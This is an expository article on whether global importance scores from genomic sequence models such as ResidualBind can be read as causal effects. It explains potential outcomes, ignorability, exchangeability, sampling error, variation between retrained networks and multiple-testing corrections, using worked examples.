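# Reading global feature importance scores as causal effects: the ignorability and exchangeability assumptions

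## Causal effects, randomised trials and importance scores

A global feature importance score measures how much a trained model's prediction changes, on average, when a researcher inserts a chosen pattern into many different inputs. The method comes from genomics, where deep neural networks make predictions from DNA or RNA sequences. Its developers compared the procedure to a randomised trial, in which treatment is assigned by chance, and concluded that the score is a causal effect. Whether they were right depends on definitions that statisticians developed for trials.

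A sequence model in genomics takes a sequence of nucleotides, written as letters, and usually predicts the result of a laboratory measurement. Common tasks, according to *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, include predicting where gene-regulating proteins bind to DNA and how accessible the DNA is inside the cell's packaging. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, introduced the score with ResidualBind, a model that predicts how strongly a protein binds to a short piece of RNA. Their data came from RNAcompete, an assay covering around 241,000 RNA sequences of 38 to 41 letters. Each sequence's binding score is a log-ratio of fluorescence readings for the RNA that the protein pulled down and for the starting mixture.

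Many such proteins favour a short recurring pattern of letters, or motif. For the protein RBFOX1 the motif is UGCAUG, which laboratory experiments have confirmed. To find out whether a model has learned a motif, researchers often use local attributions, which explain the prediction for one sequence at a time. One such method, in silico mutagenesis, replaces each letter of a sequence with each alternative and records how the prediction changes. Koo and colleagues applied it to two RNAs with high predicted binding to RBFOX1. One contained a perfect UGCAUG. In the other, every site had at least two wrong letters, and the high score apparently came from having several of these imperfect sites. The results for each RNA helped explain its own prediction but did not give the effect of UGCAUG in general.

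For a global score, the researcher takes many background sequences, which supply all the other letters, and embeds the pattern in each, that is, overwrites given positions with it. The change in prediction for one background sequence is the local effect, and the average of the local effects over a population of background sequences is the global importance. (Some global scores involve no embedding at all. The researchers behind *UniChrom*, a model of which parts of the genome touch one another, aggregated the absolute values of local attributions over a test set, which discards the direction of each effect.)

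Whether a large score for UGCAUG means that the pattern causes binding depends on which effect the score measures. Koo and colleagues argued that their procedure satisfies ignorability and exchangeability, as a randomised trial does, and so yields a causal quantity, though one seen "through the lens of the DNN", the deep neural network whose predictions stand in for measurements. That qualification makes it necessary to distinguish two effects. The model effect is the average change that the pattern causes in the model's prediction. The real effect is the average change that it would cause in the actual outcome, such as protein binding in a cell. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the same distinction for feature importance generally, between a feature changing a fitted function and an intervention on that feature changing the distribution of the real outcome. A method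 that detects one may not detect the other.

The difference came up in the original study, where ResidualBind had learned, for nearly all the RNAcompete experiments, to respond to G and C near one end of the RNA. Koo and colleagues did not know why, but noted that many steps of the assay's protocol could be the cause. If the protocol was the cause, a run of Gs and Cs has a model effect, and even an effect on the measured score, without making the protein bind any better in a cell.

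### Potential outcomes

The standard definition of a causal effect compares the outcome a unit would have with the treatment to the outcome the same unit would have without it. Neyman proposed the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974, as *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) recounts. The treatment indicator $T$ is 1 for a unit that receives the treatment and 0 for one that does not. The potential outcomes $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes the unit would have in these two cases, regardless of which one occurs, and $Y$ is the observed outcome.

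Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with an invented family of Greek gods who are candidates for heart transplants. The outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival. Here are four of them:

| Patient | Transplant $T$ | Observed $Y$ | $Y(0)$ | $Y(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheia | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Kronos | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Hera | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Zeus | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |

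Half of the potential outcomes are missing, because nobody can both give Zeus a heart and withhold it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It puts the individual effect $Y(1)-Y(0)$ out of reach for every patient in the table, so researchers usually aim at the average treatment effect instead:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

The second form is the useful one. It requires the mean of each column, and no longer both outcomes of any one patient.

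Since the family is invented, Hernán and Robins can supply the missing outcomes. Rheia would have died with a transplant and Kronos would have survived. Hera and Zeus would both have lived without one. So two of the four die if everyone gets a transplant and one dies if nobody does, and the average treatment effect is $0.5-0.25=0.25$. But in the observed data, one of the two treated patients died and so did one of the two untreated patients, a difference of zero.

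An average treatment effect can also hide individual effects. In the full family of 20, the transplant kills six members and saves six others, so the average treatment effect is zero.

### What a causal reading has to assume

Drawing up such a table requires two assumptions. One is no interference, which means that a unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment of other units. Suppose Zeus would survive his transplant if Hera did not receive one, but would die if she did, because her transplant would upset him. "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" then has no single value, so the table has no correct entry for it. *Estimating scaled treatment effects with multiple outcomes* (2016) mentions the real case of vaccine studies, where a person's risk of infection depends partly on who else has had the vaccine.

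The other is consistency, which means that the outcome observed under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment, so $Y=Y(1)$ when $T=1$ and $Y=Y(0)$ when $T=0$. Consistency fails when the name of a treatment covers several different things. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms in two parallel universes. In one he exercises less and a heart attack kills him at 49, while in the other he eats more and it does not, so "gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to have a potential outcome.

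Randomisation does not guarantee consistency. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of one operation, with identical protocols and populations. In the first, high-risk patients go to the experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. In the second, patients are assigned to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die after operations by inexperienced surgeons. The results differ because the protocol did not specify which version of the operation each patient would get. A trial also cannot reveal every failure of consistency, and *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) describes the assumption as unverifiable from any trial. Consistency and no interference often appear together as the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), as in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021).

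Ignorability concerns how units come to receive their treatment. It holds if treatment assignment is independent of the potential outcomes,

$$(Y(0),Y(1)) \perp T,$$

or if this independence holds among units that share the same measured covariates $X$, such as severity of illness. Suppose that surgeons prefer to give hearts to non-smokers and the investigators never record who smokes. Non-smokers would have tended to live longer in any case. Receiving a heart is then a sign of a better prognosis, and the assignment is not ignorable.

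Exchangeability means that the resulting treated and untreated groups would have had the same outcome distribution under the same treatment. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that if the members of the two groups changed places, one would expect similar outcomes on average. The two groups in the family of 20 are not exchangeable. Of the 13 who received a heart, 69% were in critical condition beforehand, compared with 43% of the seven who did not. If nobody had received a heart, seven of those 13 would have died, compared with three of the other seven.

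Ignorability and exchangeability are mostly two names for one condition, though usage varies. If $T$ is independent of $Y(1)$, then $Y(1)$ has the same distribution in both groups, and vice versa. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (Saarela, Stephens and Moodie, 2020) recalls an older sense, due to de Finetti, in which a sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it leaves the joint probability unchanged. The paper describes the causal sense as synonymous with part of what Rosenbaum and Rubin called ignorability in 1983. The rest of their definition is positivity, as Hernán and Robins explain. The claim that a procedure satisfies "ignorability and exchangeability" therefore covers less than it seems to, because it doesn't include consistency or no interference.

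Positivity means that every type of unit has some chance of each treatment:

$$0 < \Pr(T=1 \mid X) < 1$$

If doctors transplant a heart into every critical patient, the data contain nothing about how critical patients fare without surgery. The requirement applies only to types of unit that occur in the population of interest, and only to the covariates needed for exchangeability. Eye colour, for example, can be left out if it affects neither survival nor who gets a heart. An investigator can at least look for empty groups in the data, but cannot check exchangeability in an observational study, because that would require the entries marked with question marks in the table.

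### Why a trial's difference in means is a causal effect

In a randomised trial, the investigator in effect assigns each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genes, because both are fixed before treatment is assigned. The assignment is therefore independent of the potential outcomes, just as it is independent of the genes, and each treatment has a positive probability. Randomisation thus ensures exchangeability and positivity by design. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) explains that consistency is also needed to get from the group means to the potential outcomes.

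The derivation starts from something the investigator can compute, the mean outcome in the treated arm:

$$E[Y \mid T=1] = E[Y(1) \mid T=1]$$

This step is consistency. Every patient in the arm received the treatment, so the recorded outcome is $Y(1)$. Next,

$$E[Y(1) \mid T=1] = E[Y(1)]$$

by exchangeability. The mean of $Y(1)$ is the same among the treated as among the untreated, and so it must equal the mean over everybody. The control arm goes the same way:

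$$E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(0) \mid T=0] = E[Y(0)]$$

Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)] = \text{ATE}$$

The left side contains only observed quantities and the right side is the causal effect, so statisticians say that the data identify the effect. Positivity ensures that both conditional means exist. The no-interference assumption is needed before the first line, because it gives $Y(1)$ a single meaning. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) cautions that without it, the other conditions may not identify the effect. The exchangeability step requires only equal means in the two groups, not equal distributions.

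Exchangeability makes $T$ independent of the potential outcome $Y(1)$, but not of the observed outcome $Y$, which will differ between the arms whenever the treatment has an average effect. Hernán and Robins warn against the common mistake of confusing the two. In their example of an ideal trial, 30% of the treated and 60% of the untreated die, so the average treatment effect is $-0.3$. If the research assistants had mixed up their instructions and treated the other group instead, the expected result would have been the same.

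All of this holds in expectation, but a single small trial can miss the true effect. If the question marks for the four patients are filled in and an investigator picks two of them at random to receive transplants, there are six possible pairs of recipients. Rheia with Kronos, Rheia with Zeus, and Kronos with Zeus each give a difference in means of 0.5. The other three pairs, including Hera with Zeus, the pair in the table, give 0. The six differences average to the true value of 0.25, although no single draw produces it.

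Investigators may also assign treatment with different probabilities to different types of patient, in which case exchangeability holds only within each type. Suppose the data on the 20 gods came from a trial that gave hearts to half of the eight non-critical patients and to three quarters of the 12 critical ones. Seven of the 13 treated patients died, compared with three of the seven untreated, which suggests that transplants increase the risk of death. Within each type, however, the risk is the same with or without a transplant, at a quarter for non-critical patients and two thirds for critical ones. Weighting these risks by each type's share of the family gives a risk of $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$ under either treatment, and hence the correct average effect of zero.

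### Random assignment and random sampling

Investigators may also choose a study's units at random. Random sampling determines which units enter the study, and therefore which population the result describes. Random assignment determines which of those units get the treatment, and it makes the arms comparable. The textbook chapter *Random allocation vs random sampling* says that people often confuse the two. Statisticians separate them formally. *Robust and Efficient Estimation of Potential Outcome Means under Random Assignment* (2020) states them as separate assumptions, and *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) uses one indicator for whether a unit enters the sample and another for whether it gets the treatment.

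The average effect found in a randomised trial can differ greatly from the average effect in a population with a different mix of patients. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 40 percentage points in severe cases of a disease and does nothing in mild ones. In the country as a whole, one case in five is severe, so the average reduction is 8 points. A specialist hospital, where four cases in five are severe, runs a faultless randomised trial and can expect to find a reduction of about 32 points. That result is correct for the hospital's patients but four times the average effect for the country.

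Some researchers settle for the narrower answer on purpose. In *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (2026), the experimental sample $S$ need not be a random draw from the population, and the target is the sample average treatment effect,

$$\tau_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of units in $S$. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024) likewise separates the average effect in a finite sample from the average effect in the larger population behind it. Random sampling is what connects them. Under it, the sample effect varies by chance around the population effect, and the gap tends to shrink as the sample grows.

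In an importance score, the background sequences play the role of the patients in a trial. Koo and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random, which determined the sequences their average described. This random sampling is different from random assignment, in which sequences are chosen at random to receive the pattern.

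## Computing a global importance score and its error

Koo and colleagues' procedure, global importance analysis, begins with a hypothesis about what the model has learned, for example that UGCAUG raises the predicted binding to RBFOX1. Such hypotheses often come from local attributions for many sequences or from known motifs. The researcher then chooses the pattern and its position, draws $N$ background sequences, and runs the model on each with and without the pattern.

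Here is the calculation for four backgrounds, with invented predictions:

| Background | Without the pattern | With the pattern | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | -0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The estimated global importance is 1.0.

### The population contrast and the paired estimate

The average of the local effects estimates a difference between two population means. Let $x$ be a sequence from the data distribution, $y$ its measured outcome and $\phi$ the pattern. The global importance of $\phi$ at position $i$ is

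$$I = E[y \mid \phi \text{ embedded at } i] - E[y].$$

Both means run over sequences that vary at all the other positions, so the peculiarities of any one background average out.

In principle, a researcher could compute both means from laboratory data alone. Koo and colleagues point out that the dataset would need many sequences with the pattern at the same position and a wide variety of letters everywhere else. Even RNAcompete, with 241,000 RNAs, is too small for most questions of this kind. If its letters were evenly distributed, about 59 of its RNAs would have UGCAUG at any given position, and the expected number with copies at two given positions would be 0.014.

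Koo and colleagues therefore replaced the measurement $y$ with the model's prediction $f(x)$, which is available for any sequence. They also replaced the data distribution with an approximation from which they could draw new sequences, such as random shuffles of real ones. The estimate is

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n^{\phi,i}) - f(x_n)\right],$$

where $x_n^{\phi,i}$ is the $n$th background with the pattern embedded at position $i$. Each term in the sum is a local effect.

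The same formula works for several patterns at once if $x_n^{\phi,i}$ is a background containing all of them. A researcher can also embed the pattern at a random position in each background, which also averages over position. Klie, Laub and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, consider the range of possible analyses practically infinite, so their software provides functions for generating and altering backgrounds instead of one fixed test. *inMOTIFin* describes a more recent program that also generates backgrounds and inserts motifs into them.

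### ResidualBind and its training data

RNAcompete measures how well different RNAs compete for the same protein. *Decoding RNA–protein interactions using high-throughput methods* explains that experimenters mix the purified protein with about 75 times as many RNA molecules, so that the RNAs have to compete for it, and then pull the protein out. The fluorescence readings therefore show which sequences the protein binds preferentially, but the large excess of RNA makes the method poorly suited to measuring absolute binding strength.

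Ray, Kazan and colleagues (2013) published the data in *A compendium of RNA-binding motifs for decoding gene regulation*, which covers proteins from 24 species. Koo and colleagues used 244 of these experiments, on 207 proteins. The RNA pool has two halves, each designed to contain every possible nine-letter sequence at least eight times. Every six-letter pattern begins 64 different nine-letter sequences, so it occurs at least 512 times in each half and 1,024 times in all. Training on one half therefore exposes a model to UGCAUG in hundreds of different surroundings.

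ResidualBind is a convolutional network whose first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 letters wide, along the RNA. Later layers combine the results over longer stretches into a single predicted binding score. Koo and colleagues trained a separate network for each experiment on one half of the pool and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and measured scores averaged 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method and 0.41 for DeepBind, one of the first deep-learning models for the task. For RBFOX1, ResidualBind's correlation was 0.83.

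For the importance analyses, they shifted the binding scores to be positive, took the logarithm and standardised the result. A global importance of 1 therefore means that the pattern raises the prediction by one standard deviation of the transformed scores.

### One, two and three copies of UGCAUG

The attributions for RBFOX1 had suggested that several imperfect sites could together produce a high score. To test this, Koo and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic backgrounds of 41 letters and embedded UGCAUG at positions 4 to 9, then added a second copy at positions 11 to 16 and a third at 18 to 23. Each added copy raised the average prediction by about the same amount. Each added copy of AGAAUG, an imperfect version of the motif with two wrong letters, also raised the average prediction by a roughly constant amount.

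For two copies, $A$ and $B$, additivity means that the effect of both together equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n^{A,B}) - f(x_n^{A}) - f(x_n^{B}) + f(x_n)\right] = 0.$$

This requires four predictions for each background. A positive value would mean that the copies reinforce each other, and a negative value that they interfere. The value depends on the scale of the outcome, because effects that add on a logarithmic scale multiply once the logarithm is undone. "Additive" here refers to the transformed binding score.

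Koo and colleagues also varied the number of random letters between two copies and found a weaker combined effect when the copies were too close together. They attribute this to steric hindrance, meaning that two proteins bound side by side would get in each other's way. This is a reasonable explanation for why the training data would contain such a pattern, but the test measured only the network's predictions.

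The additivity result held for all seven kinds of background that Koo and colleagues tried. It also mostly held for the other proteins when they embedded one, two and three copies of each protein's highest-scoring pattern. This was somewhat surprising, because the network can represent much more complicated functions, and older, less accurate methods can already represent additive ones. Koo and colleagues believe ResidualBind's advantage comes from information about position, such as the spacing between sites.

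For each protein, they embedded every possible short pattern near the middle of the backgrounds and ranked the patterns by score. For RBFOX1, UGCAUG scored highest among the six-letter patterns, and the scores of its single-letter variants correlated with laboratory measurements of binding affinity.

### Ratios instead of differences

Hammelman and Gifford (2021), in *Discovering differential genome sequence activity with interpretable and efficient deep learning*, proposed a similar score called the Expected Pattern Effect. It averages ratios of predictions:

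$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_n^{\phi,i})}{f(x_n)}$$

A value of 1 means no change. Their model, DeepAccess, predicts the probability that a stretch of mouse DNA is accessible in each of ten cell types, and they wanted to compare a motif's effect between cell types. Differences are poorly suited to this comparison when the baseline probabilities differ. Rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and from 0.40 to 0.41 are both increases of 0.01, but the first doubles the probability and the second increases it by 2.5%.

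Hammelman and Gifford compared the two scores on models that predict where the proteins CTCF and USF1 bind. They trained one model on balanced data and others on data with 2, 10 and 30 times as many CTCF sites as USF1 sites, and scored 356 known motifs with each model. They report that the ratios were more stable than the differences. This is a good reason to use ratios when classes are unbalanced, but the ratio is no more causal than the difference, since both compare the same two predictions.

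If a pattern doubles the prediction in one background and halves it in another, the average ratio is 1.25, which misleadingly suggests an increase. The average log ratio is zero. Hammelman and Gifford use log ratios for their Differential Expected Pattern Effect, which subtracts the average log ratio in one cell type from that in another.

### Sampling error

Another draw of 1,000 backgrounds would give a slightly different score. The standard error describes the size of this variation:

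$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the local effects. If $s$ is 0.8 and $N$ is 1,000, the standard error is $0.8/31.6 = 0.025$. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, or about 0.05. The developers of *TSProm*, a model of tissue-specific gene regulation, use the same formula for averages of another kind of importance score.

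Koo and colleagues plot the local effects as box plots, which show how much the effect of a pattern varies from one background to another. The standard deviation measures this variation, which is a property of the model and the backgrounds. Unlike the standard error, it doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

Using the same backgrounds with and without the pattern makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a researcher instead drew 1,000 backgrounds for the predictions with the pattern and another 1,000 for the predictions without it, and that the predictions in each group had a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference would be

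$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{1000} + \frac{1^2}{1000}} = 0.045.$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would require about 3,125 backgrounds in each group. Pairing helps because a background with a high prediction without the pattern usually has a high prediction with it too, and subtracting one prediction from the other removes what they share. A local standard deviation of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 between the two predictions. If the correlation were negative, pairing would make the estimate less precise.

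The number $N$ has to count independent backgrounds, not predictions. Klie and colleagues used a model of plant promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, to test a 16-letter sequence containing the TATA box, a well-known promoter motif. They inserted the sequence at every possible position in 310 promoters of 170 letters each, which raised the predicted activity by 147% on average. They also inserted a shuffled version and a random sequence for comparison. With 155 possible positions per promoter, the TATA box alone required 48,050 predictions. But the 155 predictions for one promoter share most of their letters, so dividing by the square root of 48,050 would greatly understate the error. A safer method is to average over positions within each promoter and then compute the standard error from the 310 averages.

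The normal approximation behind the 95% interval may also be poor with few backgrounds. Hammelman and Gifford used only 24, and with a standard deviation of 0.8, a mean over 24 backgrounds would have a standard error of 0.16. They tested significance with a signed-rank test, which uses the signs of the log ratios and the order of their sizes. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, use only the signs. They compare a model's performance on each test example with and without the real value of a feature and test whether the median change is above zero. If the median were zero, each change would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the probability of any number of positive changes could be calculated exactly, as for heads in fair coin tosses. For a pattern that raises the prediction in 19 of 24 backgrounds, the probability of 19 or more increases would be 0.003. The median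 can differ from the mean, though, if a few backgrounds have very large local effects.

Statistical significance means less here than in a medical trial, and the size of an effect is more informative than its p-value. Trials are limited by the number of patients, but a researcher with a trained model can draw as many backgrounds as computing time allows. With 100,000 backgrounds in the example above, the standard error falls to 0.0025 and an effect of 0.01 becomes highly significant. Almost any pattern changes a network's average prediction slightly, so with enough backgrounds almost every pattern would be statistically significant.

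### Variation between retrained models

The standard error treats the trained network as fixed. But training begins from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so a second network trained on the same data will generally give a different score.

In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) trained Basenji2 five times, changing only the random seed. Basenji2 is a network that predicts gene activity and related measurements from long stretches of DNA. The predictions of two of the networks had a median correlation above 0.9 on parts of the human genome left out of training.

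Bajwa and colleagues then inserted known motifs near the starting points of 100 genes and averaged the change in prediction over the 100 backgrounds, much as in a global importance analysis. For some motifs, the average effect was positive in some of the five networks and negative in others. These differences in sign were generally more common when the motif was farther from the gene's starting point. They were also more common for changing one letter of a motif than for inserting the whole motif. The study may underestimate how often the signs differ, because it used genes for which the five networks' predictions were most consistently correct.

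The size of an importance score can vary considerably between networks even when its sign does not. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* compares the scores that several attribution methods gave to single-letter DNA variants across ten independently trained networks. For a typical variant, the standard deviation across networks was about 40% of the mean. Scores averaged over many backgrounds may well be steadier. If they varied as much, a score of 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.2 between networks, eight times the sampling error of 0.025.

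Whether this variation counts as error depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know how UGCAUG affects one particular network's predictions, the sampling error is enough. But a claim about what networks of this kind learn from the data, or about the real effect of UGCAUG, should not depend on the random seed, so its error should include this variation.

The remedy is to train several networks and compute the score for each. Suppose five networks, each with its own 1,000 backgrounds, give scores of 0.42, 0.55, 0.48, 0.61 and 0.44. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.079, so the standard error of the mean is $0.079/\sqrt{5} = 0.035$. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 0.40 to 0.60. This is twice as wide as the interval for a single network. If local effects vary as much as before, sampling accounts for only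 about a tenth of the variance between the five scores, so drawing more backgrounds would barely narrow the interval.

Running many networks for every analysis can take a lot of computation. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, train a single network to reproduce the average and spread of a group of networks' predictions. But the error of an importance score depends on the spread of the difference between two predictions. This can't be calculated from the spread of each prediction alone, because networks that give different predictions for a background may still give similar estimates of what the pattern adds.

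Retraining also cannot reveal errors that all the networks share. Bajwa and colleagues tested their five networks on natural DNA variants that probably affect gene expression. The networks agreed on the direction of the effect for 45% of the variants, but in about a third of those cases all five were wrong.

### Choosing the highest score

Searching through many patterns introduces another error. Even if none of the $4^6 = 4{,}096$ six-letter patterns had any average effect on the model's predictions, each score would differ from zero by some random amount. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would on average be about 3.6 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.025, that is a score of 0.09, and its 95% interval would lie entirely above zero, as would the intervals of about 100 other patterns. If the researcher also tried all 36 positions in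 a 41-letter sequence, the largest of the 147,456 scores would be about 4.5 standard errors above zero.

In practice the scores would not be independent. A researcher who embeds every pattern in the same backgrounds subtracts the same baseline predictions each time, so a chance error in the baseline shifts all the scores in the same direction. This correlation usually makes the largest score less extreme than 3.6 standard errors, but does not remove the problem.

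Picking the highest score also exaggerates real effects. If 100 patterns each had a true global importance of 0.50, the highest estimated score would be about 0.56. For UGCAUG in the RBFOX1 network, there was little danger of picking a pattern with no real effect, because laboratory experiments had already confirmed the motif. The danger is greater for a protein whose motif is unknown, especially if the best score is only slightly higher than the rest.

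One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and remains valid when the scores are correlated. Hammelman and Gifford applied it to their 356 motifs, which lowers the threshold to 0.00014. At that threshold, the pattern that raised the prediction in 19 of 24 backgrounds would no longer count as significant. For 4,096 patterns the threshold is 0.000012, and a score must be about 4.2 standard errors above zero to pass.

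The correction makes false discoveries rare, but the winning score is still too high on average. The researcher can remove this selection bias by drawing new backgrounds and scoring only the chosen pattern at the chosen position, because the chance errors that helped the pattern win in the first draw do not carry over to the new one. Giesecke and colleagues likewise test features on data that was not used in training. For a global importance score, the check requires only 2,000 more predictions.

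Fresh backgrounds will not help if the pattern scored highest because of a quirk in one network, since that network will have the same quirk on any set of backgrounds. A stricter check is to choose the pattern with one network, then measure its importance with networks trained from different random seeds, using backgrounds that were not used to choose it.

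## Whether ignorability and exchangeability hold for a model's predictions

The comparison with a randomised trial originally referred to a laboratory experiment. In the workshop paper *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, Koo and Ploenzke (2019) considered how to measure the causal effect of a pattern on an outcome such as protein binding. An experimenter would make many sequences, choose at random which of them get the pattern, randomise the letters at all the other positions, and measure the outcome for each. Koo and Ploenzke wrote that this ensures ignorability and common support (also called positivity). This is correct because the experiment is a randomised trial on molecules.

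Such experiments are slow and expensive, so they proposed using a well-trained network as a "proxy" that supplies predictions instead of measurements. They wrote that global importance analysis does precisely this. They also warned that if a network has memorised noise, its causal effects will reflect that noise.

In a revised version, posted as a preprint in February 2020, Koo and Ploenzke called the network a "surrogate" and added that they did not claim global importance analysis learns causal structure in the data. It measures only the effect of patterns "causally linked to model predictions". Some of the associations a network learns may be causal in the real system, but Koo and Ploenzke wanted laboratory experiments to confirm any new finding.

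In the 2021 paper, Koo and colleagues attributed the trial's properties to the computation, writing that global importance analysis itself satisfies "ignorability of assignment and exchangeability of treatment effect". They still limited the claim to effects on the network's predictions, and added that the result depends on how well the network has learned the relationship between sequence and outcome. But the computation has no random assignment, because every background goes through the network both with and without the pattern.

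"Exchangeability of treatment effect" is an unusual phrase, since exchangeability normally concerns the potential outcomes. Two groups can have identical treatment effects even though one would have had much higher outcomes without treatment. Comparing their means would then be misleading.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review with Koo as senior author, repeats that the method isolates a pattern's causal effect on the model's predictions. It cautions that such analyses need a model that remains reliable on sequences unlike its training data, which nobody can guarantee. The causal claim is right when limited to the model's predictions, but ignorability and exchangeability are not the reason.

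### Both potential outcomes are available

A deterministic network with fixed weights always returns the same prediction for the same sequence. The two potential outcomes for the $n$th background are therefore

$$Y_n(1) = f(x_n^{\phi,i}) \quad\text{and}\quad Y_n(0) = f(x_n),$$

and the researcher can compute both. In the table of Greek gods, half of the potential outcomes were question marks. The table of four backgrounds had none, because a background can go through the network with the pattern and then again without it.

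The importance score is the average of $Y_n(1)-Y_n(0)$ over the backgrounds, so for those backgrounds it is the average treatment effect on the network's prediction and doesn't have to be estimated. In a trial, the investigator sees $Y(1)$ only in the treated arm and needs exchangeability to extend its mean to everybody. Here $Y(1)$ is available for every background, so that step is unnecessary.

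If every background receives both treatments, there is no treatment assignment for the potential outcomes to be independent of. If each prediction is still labeled as treated or untreated, the same backgrounds appear in both groups, so the groups differ only in the pattern. This balance is exact, whereas random assignment balances the groups in a trial only on average. Ignorability is then trivially true, but the calculation does not rely on it.

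Assignment would matter only if the researcher threw away half of the predictions. Suppose the researcher runs two of the four backgrounds in the earlier table only with the pattern and the other two only without it. With the pattern in backgrounds 1 and 3, the difference in means is $1.35-(-0.15)=1.5$. With the pattern in 2 and 4, it is $0.85-0.35=0.5$. As with the transplants, the six possible choices average to the correct value, here 1.0. A researcher who tended to put the pattern into backgrounds with high baseline predictions would get too high a score. Keeping all eight predictions avoids this bias and gives 1.0.

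The comparison with a trial is more accurate when the researcher draws separate backgrounds for the two means. The researcher then observes only one potential outcome for each background, and the two groups are exchangeable because both are random draws from the same population. Koo and colleagues' definition allows this, but they chose to pair the predictions.

### What randomising the backgrounds does

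In Koo and Ploenzke's laboratory experiment, both the assignment of the pattern and the letters at the other positions were random. In the computation, only the letters are random, and choosing them is a form of sampling, not assignment.

Nagai and colleagues explain that averaging over randomised backgrounds avoids confounding from spurious patterns. A confounder in the usual sense affects both the outcome and which units get the treatment. When the researcher pairs the predictions, a spurious pattern in the background appears in both copies of the sequence, so it cannot confound the comparison. It can still change the local effect if the network's response to the pattern being tested depends on it.

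The score then depends on how many backgrounds contain the spurious pattern, just as the drug's average effect depended on how many patients had a severe case. Statisticians call this effect modification. Koo and Ploenzke called such interactions "endogenous confounders", which makes it sound as if randomisation were removing a bias. Even ten backgrounds picked by hand would give the exact average effect for those ten, though that may not be the average of interest.

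A researcher can also learn more from a network than from a trial. In the family of 20 gods, the transplant killed six members and saved six others, but no trial on them could have identified which members these were. With a network, the researcher can list every local effect, which is useful when the score is close to zero. Raskutti and colleagues define a feature as functionally null if changing it never changes the prediction for any input. A score of zero does not establish that a feature is functionally null, because positive and negative local effects may cancel, but a single nonzero local effect shows that it is not.

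### Interference and random outputs

If the weights are fixed and the network processes each sequence separately, one sequence cannot affect the prediction for another, so the no-interference assumption holds exactly. In a vaccine trial, whether it holds depends on how people infect one another.

The exception is a network whose calculation for one sequence depends on the other sequences in the same batch. ResidualBind uses batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using a mean and standard deviation. During training, these come from the current batch. For prediction, the network normally uses averages stored during training, so there is no interference. But suppose a researcher left the network in training mode and ran the backgrounds in one batch and the same backgrounds with the pattern in another. If an internal value were 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four backgrounds, and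 the pattern raised each by 5, the second batch would have 6, 7, 8 and 9. After rescaling, these values would be the same in both batches, and this part of the pattern's effect would vanish.

ResidualBind also uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training. Software normally switches it off for prediction. Some researchers leave it on to see how much the predictions vary, in which case the same sequence gives a different prediction each time. The natural solution is to define the potential outcome as the mean prediction over many runs:

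$$\bar f(x) = E_\omega[f(x,\omega)],$$

where $\omega$ stands for the random choices made in one run. Each local effect now contains noise, and the score becomes less precise. If the noise in each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent between runs, the standard deviation of the local effects rises from 0.8 to about 0.91. With 1,000 backgrounds, the standard error goes from 0.025 to 0.029.

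The researcher can often avoid this by using the same random choices with and without the pattern. The prediction is then a deterministic function of $x$ and $\omega$, and both potential outcomes are available again.

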